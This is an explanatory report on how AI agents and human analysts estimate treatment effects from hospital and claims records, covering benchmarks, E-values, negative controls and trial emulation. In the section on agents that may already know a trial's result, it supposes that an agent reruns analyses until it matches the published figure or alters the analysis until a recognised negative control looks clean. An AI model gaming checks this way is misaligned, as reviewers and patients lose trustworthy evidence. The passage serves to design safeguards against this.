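Starting follow-up at day 7 solves the problem but restricts the study to people who survived the first week. The clone-censor-weight method keeps everyone. The analyst makes two copies of each of the 1,000 patients and assigns one to each strategy, "start the drug on day 7 if alive" and "never start it". The 100 early deaths count in both. On day 7, the analyst drops the copies that no longer match what the patient did, which leaves 450 in each strategy, and gives each remaining copy a weight of 2 so that the 450 represent all 900 survivors. Each strategy then has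 another 90 weighted deaths, for a total of 190 in 1,000, or 19%.

The weights are this simple only because the drug went to a random half of the survivors. In real data, they have to account for why some patients started treatment. *Partitioning Time* uses simulations to show that the method can be biased when the analyst divides follow-up into intervals and treatment comes before the outcome within an interval.

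A sequential design analyzes the data as if a new small trial began each day. Everyone still eligible enters that day's trial, as treated if they received the treatment that day and as untreated otherwise. The same patient can appear in several trials, so the confidence interval has to account for this repetition.

### Which variables models choose

In a 2026 perspective in *npj Digital Medicine*, researchers describe asking an AI system for the causal effect of smoking on heart attack risk. In one example, the system wrote working code and produced statistical output without any causal model. In another, it drew a causal diagram that had little to do with medical knowledge, then ignored it in the analysis. Two examples can't show how often these failures happen, but the second resembles the eye study, where sound plans did not reliably lead to matching code.

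In *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed*, Aziz and Brookhart (2025) tested diagrams that two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1, drew for a hypothetical study of whether statins prevent cardiovascular disease in adults. They gave GPT-4o four kinds of prompt and o1 one, and ran each three times, which produced 15 diagrams. They checked the diagrams for seven items based on a standard heart risk score: age, gender, race, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and diabetes.

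None of the 15 diagrams included all seven items, though seven diagrams included six. All 15 left out race. The three o1 diagrams also left out cholesterol, which is a more obvious failure in a study of statins. One GPT-4o diagram had an arrow in both directions between statins and cholesterol, when it needed separate entries for cholesterol before and after treatment. Some runs also invented references, and in the worst run four of the ten sources did not exist.

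The checklist is a rough guide because a risk score lists predictors of the disease, and a predictor is a confounder only if it is also related to who gets the treatment. Race may well meet that condition in many health systems. Rerunning the models would not have exposed the omission because every run made it.

In *SurroPilot*, Li and Wei (2026) ran a larger test with newer models, using data from ACTG175, a randomised trial of HIV drugs with 24 candidate variables. Each model chose covariates 100 times, and Li and Wei compared its choices with an expert list of ten. Two of the ten were essential, the patient's CD4 immune cell count at the start and previous antiretroviral treatment. The models included Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024, and two GPT-5.4 models from 2026.

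| Model | Share of the experts' list found | Share of choices on the list | Runs with starting CD4 count | Runs with previous treatment | Runs with both (possible range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 13% | 40% | 15% | 7% | 0–7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33% | 76% | 90% | 27% | 17–27% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 91% | 58% | 83% | 95% | 78–83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 57% | 92% | 92% | 84–92% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Li and Wei report that GPT-5.4-nano chose both essential variables in 89% of runs, but the true figure can't be above 83%, the share of runs in which it chose the CD4 count. Their figures for choosing both are averages of the separate rates for each variable.

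The improvement over the 2024 models is large, but Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 are also smaller models that a hospital can run on its own computers. GPT-5.4 still missed at least one essential variable in 8 to 16% of runs, and about four in ten of the variables it chose were not on the experts' list. Extra variables do little harm if they describe the patient before treatment, but they can bias the result if the treatment has already affected them. Both GPT models identified the CD4 count at 20 weeks as the mediator in every run. Because the trial assigned treatment at random, the test does not show whether a model can work out why doctors treated some patients and not others.

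*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested GPT-5.3, a model from early 2026, on 174 causal questions with real datasets from published papers and textbooks, including some from studies without random assignment. To pass a question, the model had to control for every variable needed to remove confounding and leave out colliders, mediators and any other post-treatment variables. It passed 123 questions (71%), left out a required variable on 42 and included a harmful one on 10.

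Many of the omissions came from 24 questions about a home-visit programme for infants, where GPT-5.3 treated the data as a randomised trial and adjusted for none of the 25 baseline variables in the dataset. The original programme was a randomised trial, but researchers later removed some of the treated children to create an observational dataset, so the model may have remembered the trial. An agent could make the same mistake with other famous datasets it recognises. The papers in the benchmark come from political science, so the 71% is not an estimate for hospital records.

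GPT-5.3's estimate fell inside the reference confidence interval on 83% of questions, but its full design was correct on only 38%. A reviewer who sees a plausible estimate therefore can't assume that the agent chose its variables properly.

### Models against human teams on hospital data

*Leveraging Generative AI for Interpretable Clinical Decision Making Through Causal Graphs*, by Ahsen, Kittani and colleagues, describes the Midwest Healthcare Conference Causal Diagram Challenge. Three teams of people with no formal training in causal inference drew causal diagrams for the effect of steroids on death within 28 days of COVID-19. A year later, four models from 2025 received the same materials. The data came from the hospital records of 2,074 patients at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, but neither the teams nor the models saw individual records.

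The same software then used each diagram to estimate the effect in three groups of patients, divided by severity. It did this 500 times per group, each time redrawing patients at random from the dataset. Ahsen and colleagues counted how many of each diagram's 1,500 estimates fell inside the confidence intervals from the RECOVERY trial. They also included a minimal diagram that adjusted only for age.

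| Diagram | Variables adjusted for | Estimates inside the trial's intervals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 13 | 62.4% |
| Human team 1 | 5 | 61.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 61.3% |
| Age only | 1 | 59.7% |
| Human team 2 | 5 | 59.3% |
| Human team 3 | 4 | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus | 9 | 57.3% |

Ahsen and colleagues conclude that the models performed about as well as the people. The figures support that, but they also show that this test barely separates good diagrams from poor ones, since adjusting only for age beat four of the seven real entries. In the sickest group, no diagram produced an estimate inside the trial's interval, which suggests that the records lacked something important or that the group was too small.

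The team reports a p-value of 0.032 for o3's advantage over age alone. That test treats every redrawn dataset as a new observation, so generating more of them would lower the p-value even with no new patients. Three clinicians rated the plausibility of the arrows without knowing who had drawn each diagram, and gave people and models nearly identical averages (2.38 and 2.37 out of 3). They rated only the arrows drawn, so leaving out a confounder did not lower a diagram's score.

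People also had to change three of the four model diagrams before the analysis would run properly. For o3, they stopped adjusting for sex and coronary artery disease. For DeepSeek R1, they removed an inflammation marker because it was a mediator.

A second experiment is more informative about time zero. Ahsen and colleagues asked the models to write a conventional analysis without a diagram. Only 0.8% of o3's estimates for the mildest group fell inside the trial's interval, down from 97.8% with its diagram. DeepSeek's code never produced an estimate. All the models mishandled immortal time, the rules for who could start treatment, and the layout of the data, which had one row per patient per day.

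Ahsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the diagrams. But in the diagram experiment, the researchers had already arranged the data as a sequence of daily trials and supplied the software that estimated the effect. A patient who started steroids on day 2 was listed as untreated in the trials for days 0 and 1 and as treated in the trial for day 2, so the models didn't have to work this out. The results therefore show that these 2025 models did badly when they had to handle time themselves, but not how much a diagram alone would have helped.

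### When the groups barely overlap

Adjustment also requires some similar patients in both the treated and untreated groups. If doctors gave a drug to every severe case, there would be no untreated severe cases to compare them with, and a regression model would extrapolate from mild cases without a warning.

Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026) describe running into this problem at Netflix in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*. They wanted to know whether subscribers who tried a new type of entertainment were more likely to stay. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from a written plan, ran a defensible regression and wrote a polished report. When the same model worked inside a structured workflow, its estimate was only a quarter as large.

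The workflow had checked each subscriber's estimated probability of trying the new product and found it was tiny for nearly everyone. It then compared only people who might plausibly have either tried the product or not. That restriction may explain part of the difference, since the effect in this group need not equal the effect among all subscribers. As Chou and colleagues acknowledge, such studies have no known right answer outside simulations and rare benchmarks, so the smaller estimate isn't proven correct. In their system, the agent runs the checks, but people write the plan and decide which variables to control for.

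### Can an agent settle confounding from the data alone?

There is a general argument that it can't, no matter how capable it is:

1. A treatment's effect on a patient is the difference between what happens with the treatment and what would have happened without it. The patient's record contains only one of these.
2. An analyst therefore has to compare different patients. The comparison is fair only if, after adjustment, the untreated patients show what would have happened to the treated ones.
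3. Whether they do depends on why each patient was or wasn't treated and on which variables cause which. Different answers to these questions can produce exactly the same data.
4. An agent that has only the data cannot tell which answer is true, so it can't establish that its estimate is free of confounding.

The argument depends most on the third step, and the table of 2,000 patients shows that this step is correct. In the original version, patients were severely ill before treatment, doctors preferred to treat severe cases, and the drug lowered the risk of death by a quarter. Now suppose that every number in the table stays the same, but doctors assigned the drug on day 1 by tossing a coin, "severe" describes the patient's condition on day 3, and the drug made patients severely ill. Severity is then a mediator, so the right answer is the crude ratio of 1.75, which means the drug raises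 the risk of death.

An agent would usually have more than the numbers to work with. A timestamp that puts the severity score before the first dose rules out the second version. Some diagrams imply that two variables should be unrelated, which an analyst can check, and negative controls can reveal bias that nobody suspected. This evidence can rule out some explanations, but an unmeasured confounder may still be consistent with everything in the database.

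Agents don't work from the data alone, because language models have absorbed an enormous amount of medical literature, and this limits what the argument proves. GPT-5.4 found most of the experts' covariates from a description of the dataset. Newer models are also very good at reasoning from a causal description. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave models invented stories about what causes what, along with matching data. In one story, soil type affects both whether farmers irrigate and how much soil they lose, but nobody has measured soil type. When the available information could not identify an effect, the correct response was to decline to answer.

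GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of the tasks that Leban and colleagues scored as right or wrong, compared with 81% for the older GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 69%, although its provider's safety filters blocked some of the tasks. These results suggest that the logic of identification is becoming easy for the best models. But every story given to the models included which variables cause which, and a hospital database doesn't contain that information.

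Researchers also disagree about whether models reason about causes or repeat what they have read. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark on which 17 models did about as well as chance at inferring causes from described correlations. Those models are old, and repetition isn't necessarily a weakness when choosing what to adjust for. An agent that remembers that smoking causes heart disease can identify smoking as a confounder in a statin study. Memory is less useful for a new disease or an unusual drug, or when the reason for treatment was specific to one hospital. For example, in the spring of 2020, a model could not have learned from the literature which COVID-19 patients Spanish doctors were choosing not to treat.

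Human analysts face the same limit. The human teams in the Midwest challenge did no better than the models. Aziz and Brookhart note that two researchers with the same data but different diagrams may disagree even about the direction of an effect, and that only an experiment could show whose approach was less biased. *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)* calls the lack of guidance on building these diagrams a cause for concern.

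In principle, the argument applies equally to human analysts and agents, so neither should claim from the data alone that an adjusted estimate is free of confounding. In practice, a human analyst in the hospital can ask the doctors why some patients didn't get the drug. An agent could ask its user, but that only helps if the user knows the answer.

### Filling the gap with clinical notes

The reasons for a treatment decision often appear only in free text. A doctor may write that a patient was too frail for surgery without entering a code for frailty. Language models can extract such details from thousands of notes, which could turn an unmeasured confounder into a measured one. But a note written after treatment may reflect what has happened to the patient since.

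Suppose a drug halves deaths, so that 100 of 1,000 treated and 200 of 1,000 untreated patients die. A model uses discharge summaries to label patients as frail. Because the summaries of dying patients describe weakness and decline, it labels everyone who died as frail, along with 10% of the survivors. Among patients labeled frail, 100 of 190 treated patients (53%) and 200 of 280 untreated patients (71%) died. Nobody died among the patients not labeled frail. Adjusting for this label changes the risk ratio from 0.50 to 0.74 and hides about half of the benefit.

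The label would look excellent by the usual standards because it predicts death extremely well. Fujita and Hattori (2026), in *Information Set Emulation*, argue that an extracted feature needs evidence about its timing and causal role before it can enter the model. They distinguish four times that can be confused in a record: when the clinical fact was true, when someone measured it, when someone wrote it down, and when the treating doctor could have known it. A note from day 5 may correctly describe symptoms from before treatment. If a blood sample was taken before treatment but the result came back afterwards, the result can describe the patient's condition but can't explain the doctor's decision.

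Fujita and Hattori's rule leaves a feature out of the main estimate if it could plausibly be a mediator or a sign of the outcome, even if it could also be a baseline characteristic. The analyst then reports separately how the answer would change under each possible interpretation of the feature. This cautious rule may exclude the one sentence that explains why the doctor withheld the drug. Fujita and Hattori have tested their approach only on synthetic data, so nobody yet knows how reliably a model can sort features from real notes.

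The same problem affects diagnosis codes, because hospitals usually assign them for billing after the stay has ended. A code for kidney failure may refer to a condition the patient arrived with or to damage from the treatment. An agent that adjusts for every diagnosis from the current admission will often adjust for both existing conditions and harm caused by the treatment.

### How strong would a missing confounder have to be?

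If nobody can rule out an unmeasured confounder, an analyst can at least calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the result. Suppose a confounder is a times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones, and it multiplies the risk of death by b. The most it can distort the risk ratio is by a factor of

ab / (a + b − 1)

In the first example, severe illness was four times as common in the treated group and made death five times as likely. The limit on the distortion is therefore 20/8, or 2.5. The actual distortion was 1.75/0.75, or 2.33.

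The E-value is the strength a confounder would need if a and b were equal. Setting E²/(2E − 1) equal to the observed risk ratio RR and solving for E gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the crude ratio of 1.75, the E-value is 1.75 + √(1.75 × 0.75), or 2.90. A confounder that was 2.9 times as common among treated patients and multiplied their risk by 2.9 could produce the whole association even if the drug had no effect. Severity, with corresponding ratios of 4 and 5, was more than strong enough to do this.

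The formula works only for ratios above 1, so an analyst has to invert ratios below 1 first. A ratio of 0.80 becomes 1.25, which gives an E-value of 1.81. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, Zhang and Feng, 2026) gives a version of the formula that replaces RR − 1 with its absolute value. An agent that applied this version directly to 0.80 would get 1.20 instead of 1.81.

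Xiang and colleagues tested four models, none newer than 2025, on 11 E-values from four published studies. They gave the models the effect sizes but not the formula. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced all 11 exactly, while DeepSeek V3 was off by up to 0.23. The models also rated whether unmeasured confounding was "unlikely", "possibly" or "highly likely" to explain each result. DeepSeek chose "possibly" every time. The other three generally gave lower ratings as the E-value rose, and all three chose "unlikely" for the highest, 4.25.

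The models were sometimes more cautious than the original researchers. In one study, the researchers found E-values of 2.02 and 1.83 for two kinds of passive exposure to smoke and considered confounding an implausible explanation, while all four models rated it possible. The models' verdicts matched the size of the E-values, which Xiang and colleagues take as a sign that the models interpret E-values well. That is a modest test, because nobody knows how much confounding the 11 results contain.

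The Spanish team's adjusted odds ratio for hydroxychloroquine was 0.44. Entering 1/0.44 directly into the E-value formula gives 3.97, close to the value that three models rated as safe. Because 30% of the untreated patients died, it is more accurate to convert the odds ratio to a risk ratio first, which lowers the E-value to about 3.2. Either figure would have looked reassuring in 2020, but randomised trials, which give a better idea of the drug's effect, then found no benefit.

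The E-value covers only confounding, so immortal time or selection on a collider could have contributed to the Spanish result even without a confounder that strong. But those records did contain strong risk factors, such as low oxygen saturation, which was associated with 3.6 times the risk of death and which the Spanish team could rarely adjust for.

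## Testing a study against effects already known

When an agent matches a published observational study, as RWE-bench requires, this is only weak evidence that its answer is right, because

published estimate = true effect + bias + chance error

If the agent analyses the same patients in the same way as the original study, its estimate will have the same bias and chance error, so the two estimates will match however large the bias is.

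A better test uses questions whose answers are known from outside the database. For some pairs of treatment and outcome, researchers already know there is no effect, and for others, randomised trials have measured the effect.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a treatment and outcome pair known to have no causal link. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego, 2022) gives an example from flu vaccine research. A flu vaccine can't plausibly prevent injuries, so researchers checked whether vaccination was associated with hospital stays for injury. If the two are associated, vaccinated people probably differ from unvaccinated people in some way that the analysis hasn't accounted for, and the same difference may distort the result for flu.

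Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, say that a control meant to detect bias must have no causal link between the drug and the outcome, and must share its sources of bias with the real question. To establish the first condition, they suggest checking that the drug's label doesn't list the outcome as a side effect and that large studies have looked for an association without finding one. Software can do part of that search. The second condition is harder to check because it depends on why doctors treated some patients and not others.

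Negative controls are easy to run once an agent has written the code, because the harness can replace the outcome and run the same program again. They can also expose programming errors. In the laboratory join described earlier, repeated rows made the confidence interval less than a third as wide as it should have been. If that code ran on many unbiased negative controls of similar size, about 55% of them would appear statistically significant, instead of the expected 5%.

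### Empirical calibration

A single negative control can give a misleading result by chance. Empirical calibration uses many of them, often dozens, to measure how far a study's estimates tend to be off:

1. Run the study's analysis on every negative control and take the logarithm of each ratio, so that "no effect" is 0.
2. Fit a normal distribution to the biases, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The estimates also vary by chance, so the fit has to remove that part. If they have a standard deviation of 0.18 and each has a standard error of 0.10, the bias has a spread of √(0.18² − 0.10²), or 0.15.
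3. Compare the real estimate with the results this study would tend to produce if the treatment did nothing.

For an estimate b with standard error s, *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* gives the comparison in step 3 as

z = (b − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

Suppose the mean bias is 0.20, the spread is 0.15, and the real estimate is 0.40 with a standard error of 0.10. The usual z-score ignores bias and is 0.40/0.10, or 4.0, which gives a p-value of about 0.00006. The calibrated z-score is

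(0.40 − 0.20) / √(0.15² + 0.10²) = 0.20/0.18 = 1.1

with a p-value of 0.27. As ratios, the original result is 1.49 (1.23 to 1.81) and the calibrated one is 1.22 (0.86 to 1.74), assuming that the bias is the same size whether or not the treatment works.

Collecting more patients would hardly help. Even if the standard error fell to zero, the z-score would rise only to 0.20/0.15, or 1.3. In a very large database, an ordinary p-value can therefore be tiny even when bias could explain the whole result.

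The spread can matter even when the average bias is negligible. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, a recent large cohort study, used 22 negative controls, and their fitted mean was a hazard ratio of 1.023, which is practically no bias. But 10 of the 22 had p-values below the study's strict threshold of 0.00625, when fewer than one would be expected to by chance. After calibration, none of the controls did, and neither did any of the eight skin diseases the study was about.

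Researchers can also keep the outcome the same and vary the treatment. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones*, a study of antibiotics and tears or bulges in the aorta, lists 38 control drugs, including vitamin C and the allergy drug cetirizine.

Hwang and colleagues tested calibration on simulated data with known true effects. The calibrated 95% intervals contained the true effect more often under most kinds of bias, especially unmeasured confounding, but the estimates did not consistently move closer to it. Calibration is therefore more useful for showing how uncertain a result is than for correcting it.

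The method assumes that the bias in the real question resembles the biases in the controls. Hwang and colleagues mention ingrown nails as a control in a comparison of two anticoagulants. If doctors chose between the drugs based on a patient's stroke risk, ingrown nails might show little of the resulting bias.

A study can also pass every negative control because it can't detect anything. If an agent read the wrong column and effectively sorted patients into treatment groups at random, it would correctly find that the drug had no effect on ingrown nails, but it would also miss a real effect on strokes. The test therefore needs some effects known to exist. Researchers can take these from randomised trials or create artificial ones by adding extra cases to a negative control, though the artificial ones are likely to have the same bias as the control they came from.

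### Copying a randomised trial

In target trial emulation, researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial they would ideally run, then copy each part of it as closely as the records allow. The protocol covers who can enter, which treatments to compare, when follow-up starts and which outcome to count. This prevents design errors such as immortal time bias. Emulation can't ensure that the records contain every confounder, as Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2025) point out in *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*. But if someone has already run the trial, researchers can compare its result with the emulation's to check how well the emulation worked.

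The RCT-DUPLICATE project compared analyses of insurance claims from three US databases with the known results of 32 drug trials. The team chose trials that seemed possible to replicate with claims data, matched patients on more than 100 characteristics and registered each protocol before the analysis (Wang and Schneeweiss, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, 2023).

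The correlation between the trial and database results was 0.82 overall, 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team could copy closely, and 0.53 for the other 16, two of which had no single database estimate to compare. A high correlation means that drugs with larger effects in the trials also tended to have larger effects in the database, though the two effects could still differ in size. The team defined the two groups after the main analysis, so the difference between 0.93 and 0.53 may be partly due to how it divided the trials.

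In these five examples, a ratio below 1 favours the drug under test:

| Trial | Close copy? | Trial result | Database, unadjusted | Database, adjusted | Control outcome as expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | Yes | 0.87 (0.78–0.97) | 0.57 | 0.82 (0.76–0.87) | Yes |
| ROCKET AF (atrial fibrillation) | Yes | 0.79 (0.66–0.96) | 0.76 | 0.70 (0.62–0.80) | No |
| ONTARGET (blood pressure drugs) | Yes | 1.01 (0.94–1.09) | 0.68 | 0.83 (0.77–0.90) | No |
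| PARADIGM-HF (heart failure) | No | 0.80 (0.73–0.87) | 0.95 | 1.02 (0.91–1.14) | Yes |
| IMPACT (chronic lung disease) | No | 0.85 (0.80–0.90) | 1.22 | 1.13 (1.04–1.23) | Yes |

For LEADER, adjustment removed most of a large bias. For IMPACT, the database study found an effect in the opposite direction from the trial's. Patients in that trial had to stop their existing treatment when they entered, which can cause flare-ups, and the team couldn't reproduce this with claims data. The two studies may therefore have measured different effects. Even a close copy of a trial can fail to match its result. The database version of ONTARGET suggested a 17% benefit that the trial did not find.

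The control-outcome results in the last column did not separate good emulations from bad ones. The emulations of PARADIGM-HF and IMPACT passed their control checks but did not reproduce the trial results, while the emulation of ROCKET AF failed its check and came fairly close. Each emulation had only one or two controls, far fewer than empirical calibration normally uses. Control outcomes also can't show that an emulation and its trial were designed to answer different questions.

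Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, found the same pattern across 106 comparisons from 49 studies, some of them from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between emulation and trial results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 comparisons in which the emulation matched the trial more closely.

### What a better agent can't fix

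An agent that analyses insurance claims lacks the same information as the RCT-DUPLICATE team did. If it emulated IMPACT and reported 1.13, it would match a skilled team's work but contradict the trial. If it reported 0.85, a reviewer should ask how it reached that figure. A fair test would therefore compare the agent's result with the trial's and with that of a careful human emulation on the same data. If the agent disagrees with the human emulation, that points to the agent's choices or mistakes, but if both disagree with the trial in the same way, that points to the data or the question.

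More advanced statistics don't necessarily help either. In *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used UK health records to study two drugs with known effects on death. In trials of patients with heart failure, beta-blockers reduce deaths (a ratio of 0.69) and digoxin makes practically no difference (0.99). The team tried four methods of adjustment. One used a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to process each patient's full coded history.

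None of the four methods reproduced either trial result. Their estimates ranged from 1.03 to 1.18 for beta-blockers, making drugs that save lives appear useless or harmful, and from 1.28 to 2.30 for digoxin. The team then simulated treatments and deaths for the beta-blocker patients, with a true ratio of 0.61 and every confounder recorded. This time the four methods gave estimates between 0.61 and 0.66. The methods worked when the records held the necessary information, which suggests the real records lacked something important about why doctors prescribed the drugs.

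If an agent recovered some of that information from clinical notes, a trial comparison could show whether the notes had improved the answer.

### Biomni and TrialCalibre

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York used an agent called Biomni to emulate five trials of anticoagulants for atrial fibrillation. Phylo, the company behind Biomni, describes the work in *Scaling Agentic Clinical Trial Emulation Using Real-World EHR Data at Mount Sinai* (2026). Biomni read the trial protocols, chose the drug and diagnosis codes, built cohorts from OMOP records covering 12 million patients, adjusted for confounders and fitted survival models. It ran the whole analysis three times per trial, making its own choices each time.

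The team then used a statistical model to estimate how the emulated results at Mount Sinai usually differed from the trial results. Four of the trials compared a newer anticoagulant with warfarin. When the team held out each of these trials in turn, the trial's published result fell inside the model's 95% prediction interval. For the fifth trial, which used aspirin as the comparison, the model reduced the prediction error by 86.5%.

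These results are encouraging, but four out of four is weak evidence. If the intervals covered only 80% of trials, all four predictions would still succeed 41% of the time. Wide intervals would make success easy. Phylo's account doesn't give the intervals' width or the hazard ratios, though it refers readers to a preprint. The successful predictions came from the calibrated model, so they don't show that Biomni's own estimates were close to the trial results.

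The newer anticoagulants looked consistently less beneficial in the Mount Sinai records than in the trials. Phylo suggests that the hospital manages warfarin unusually well, or that its prescribing and recording of outcomes differ. The agent could also produce this pattern by repeating a mistake, such as putting some patients in the wrong treatment group in every run, which would make the two groups look more alike and shrink the apparent benefit. The calibration model would treat this error as a feature of the hospital. Expert-built emulations on the same records would help separate the two explanations.

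*TrialCalibre* (Habibdoust and Song, 2025) proposes a similar system but reports no results. Several agents would emulate a completed trial in a database, measure how far the result differed from the trial's, and use that difference to adjust an emulation of a trial testing a new use for the same drug.

For example, the ratio in the ROCKET AF trial was 0.79, and the RCT-DUPLICATE estimate was 0.70. If a database study of a new use gave 0.75, the simplest correction would be to multiply it by 0.79/0.70, which gives 0.85. But the difference between 0.79 and 0.70 is small enough to be chance, so the correction might add error instead of removing bias. The interval around the corrected result has to account for that uncertainty.

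The correction also assumes that the bias is similar in both uses, although doctors may prescribe the drug for different reasons in each. In TrialCalibre, one agent would judge whether this assumption holds from the medical literature, with feedback from experts. Habibdoust and Song acknowledge that automating this judgement is an open research problem.

### When the agent may already know the result

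The trials that Biomni emulated are famous, so their results were almost certainly in the training data of its language model. Biomni also searched the literature for how much results from health records usually differ from trial results for each drug comparison, and that search would probably have turned up the trials' results again.

An agent that knows a trial's published result can match it without copying the number. The agent makes many defensible choices about codes, follow-up and confounders, and can rerun the analysis with different choices if the result looks wrong. If each version has a 20% chance of agreeing with the trial, an agent that tries ten independent versions and keeps the best match has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of agreement. Real versions overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but still well above 20%.

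Human researchers can also steer an analysis toward a known result. In all 49 studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the emulation came after the trial's publication, and only 17 had a public protocol or registration. Wang and colleagues also cite an older analysis of 16 comparisons in which the observational study came first. Those studies considerably overestimated the benefits of treatment, though weaker study designs may explain part of the overestimate.

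The simplest protection is to freeze the code before anyone compares its result with the trial. The harness should also wait until the code is frozen to run the negative controls, because an agent that sees ingrown nails on a list of outcomes may recognise them as a control and keep changing the analysis until the effect disappears. Removing the trial's name from the instructions helps less, because the drugs and entry rules often identify the trial.

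Predicting the result of a trial that hasn't reported yet is a much stronger test. The RCT-DUPLICATE team did this twice, and both predictions met all three of its criteria for agreement. For CAROLINA, a diabetes trial, it predicted 0.91 and the trial found 0.98 (0.84 to 1.14). The success with PRONOUNCE, a prostate cancer trial, means less because the trial's interval was so wide (0.59 to 2.79) that almost any reasonable prediction would have fallen inside it. Fan and colleagues note that such predictions are uncommon, and that in one prominent recent case the trial's findings differed from the emulation's.

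Agents could make this kind of test routine, because they can produce emulations quickly and many trials publish their protocols years before their results. A hospital could register an agent's predictions for 30 ongoing trials and compare them with the results later. The model couldn't have memorised the results, because they wouldn't exist when it made its predictions. However, the test would be slow, and the agent might be out of date by the time the results arrived.

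### From old questions to new ones

An agent that reproduces the results of past trials may not do as well on the questions people want it to answer. The RCT-DUPLICATE team selected trials with enough patients and well-recorded outcomes, and most established drugs have a large literature on who receives them and why. A new drug may have few users, and doctors may prescribe it for reasons nobody has described yet. Accurate results for anticoagulants are therefore little evidence that an agent will be accurate for a new cancer drug, even in the same database.

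Yang and colleagues also note that the decisive check in RCT-DUPLICATE was comparison with the trial itself, but a new question has no trial to compare against. They would treat an emulation without a trial as a hypothesis that still needs confirmation, even if the researchers registered the protocol and ran negative controls.

One advantage of negative controls for new questions is that researchers can run them in the new study itself, with the same patients, drug and code. Many failures would be good reason to distrust the main result. Even if every control passes, an unmeasured reason for prescribing the drug could have affected the main outcome without affecting any of the controls.

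## Different answers from the same data

A hospital that gives an agent the same question and records twice may get two different answers, even if neither analysis contains a mistake. A language model's output is partly random, so the same agent with the same prompt can write different code each time. There may be several defensible ways to do the analysis, such as keeping or excluding patients with a past cancer, and chance often determines which one a run uses. The person who writes the prompt can also steer the agent toward a result, deliberately or not.

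These differences between analyses are separate from sampling error, which arises because a study includes some patients and not others. The confidence interval covers only sampling error. It narrows as the number of patients grows, but two analysts who define the outcome differently can still get different results from a database of ten million people.

Differences between analysts can add about as much uncertainty as the standard errors researchers already report. *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 164 human teams tested the same hypotheses on the same financial data. The interquartile range of their estimates (the width of the middle half) was similar to the standard error of a single estimate. If the estimates were normally distributed, an interquartile range of one standard error would correspond to a standard deviation of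 0.74 standard errors. If the two kinds of error were also independent, the combined standard error would be √(1² + 0.74²), or 1.24 times the usual one, so an interval that covered both would need to be about a quarter wider.

### How often human analysts disagree

The best human baseline comes from the social and behavioural sciences. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five people independently reanalysed the original data for each of 100 claims, one per published study. The project involved 457 analysts and 504 reanalyses, according to *Same Data, Different Results* (2026) from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law.

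Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. They agreed much less on the size of the effect, with 34% of the results within 0.05 standard deviations of the original and 57% within 0.20. Other researchers assessed whether the reanalyses were statistically appropriate, so incompetence probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

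The institute reported that observational studies held up less well than experiments, which suggests that hospital records may leave even more room for disagreement. Some older evidence of this comes from drug research. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites work in which estimates for the same drug and outcome changed direction or significance depending on the study design and the database.

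So an agent that disagrees with a published paper a quarter of the time may be doing no worse than a person. This is another reason not to blame agents for the whole shortfall on RWE-bench, although those agents received a protocol that specified many of the choices the human reanalysts had to make themselves.

### Where 150 agents diverged

Gao and Xiao gave identical instructions to 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The model was Sonnet 4.6 for 100 of them and Opus 4.6 for the other 50. Each agent worked alone on about 7 billion rows of trades and price quotes for a fund that tracks the American stock market. It had to estimate how six features of the market changed between 2015 and 2024, and could choose its own measures and statistical models.

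| Feature of the market | Middle half of the estimates (% per year) | Main choice behind the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −0.74 to +1.70 | Two ways to test whether past prices predict later ones |
| Quoted spread | −6.63 to −6.21 | Raw values or logarithms |
| Realized spread | +2.33 to +7.61 | How much weight each trade gets |
| Trading volume | −4.60 to +6.09 | Dollars or shares |
| Volatility within the day | +3.00 to +3.54 | Raw values or logarithms |
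| Price impact | −13.23 to −2.89 | Different measures of how trades move prices |

Ninety agents measured trading volume in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year, while 60 measured it in shares and found a decline of nearly 5%. Both results were right, because the share price roughly doubled over the period. Agents that used the same measure agreed almost perfectly, and the choice of measure accounted for 95% of the variation between agents.

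The same thing could easily happen when a hospital asks agents whether its antibiotic use has increased. If more patients now receive antibiotics but for fewer days each, an agent that counts patients will find an increase, while one that counts days of treatment may find a decrease. More data would make each estimate more precise but wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

By contrast, the instructions defined the quoted spread exactly, as the difference between the best asking price and the best bid. All 150 agents found that it had fallen, and their estimates were close together.

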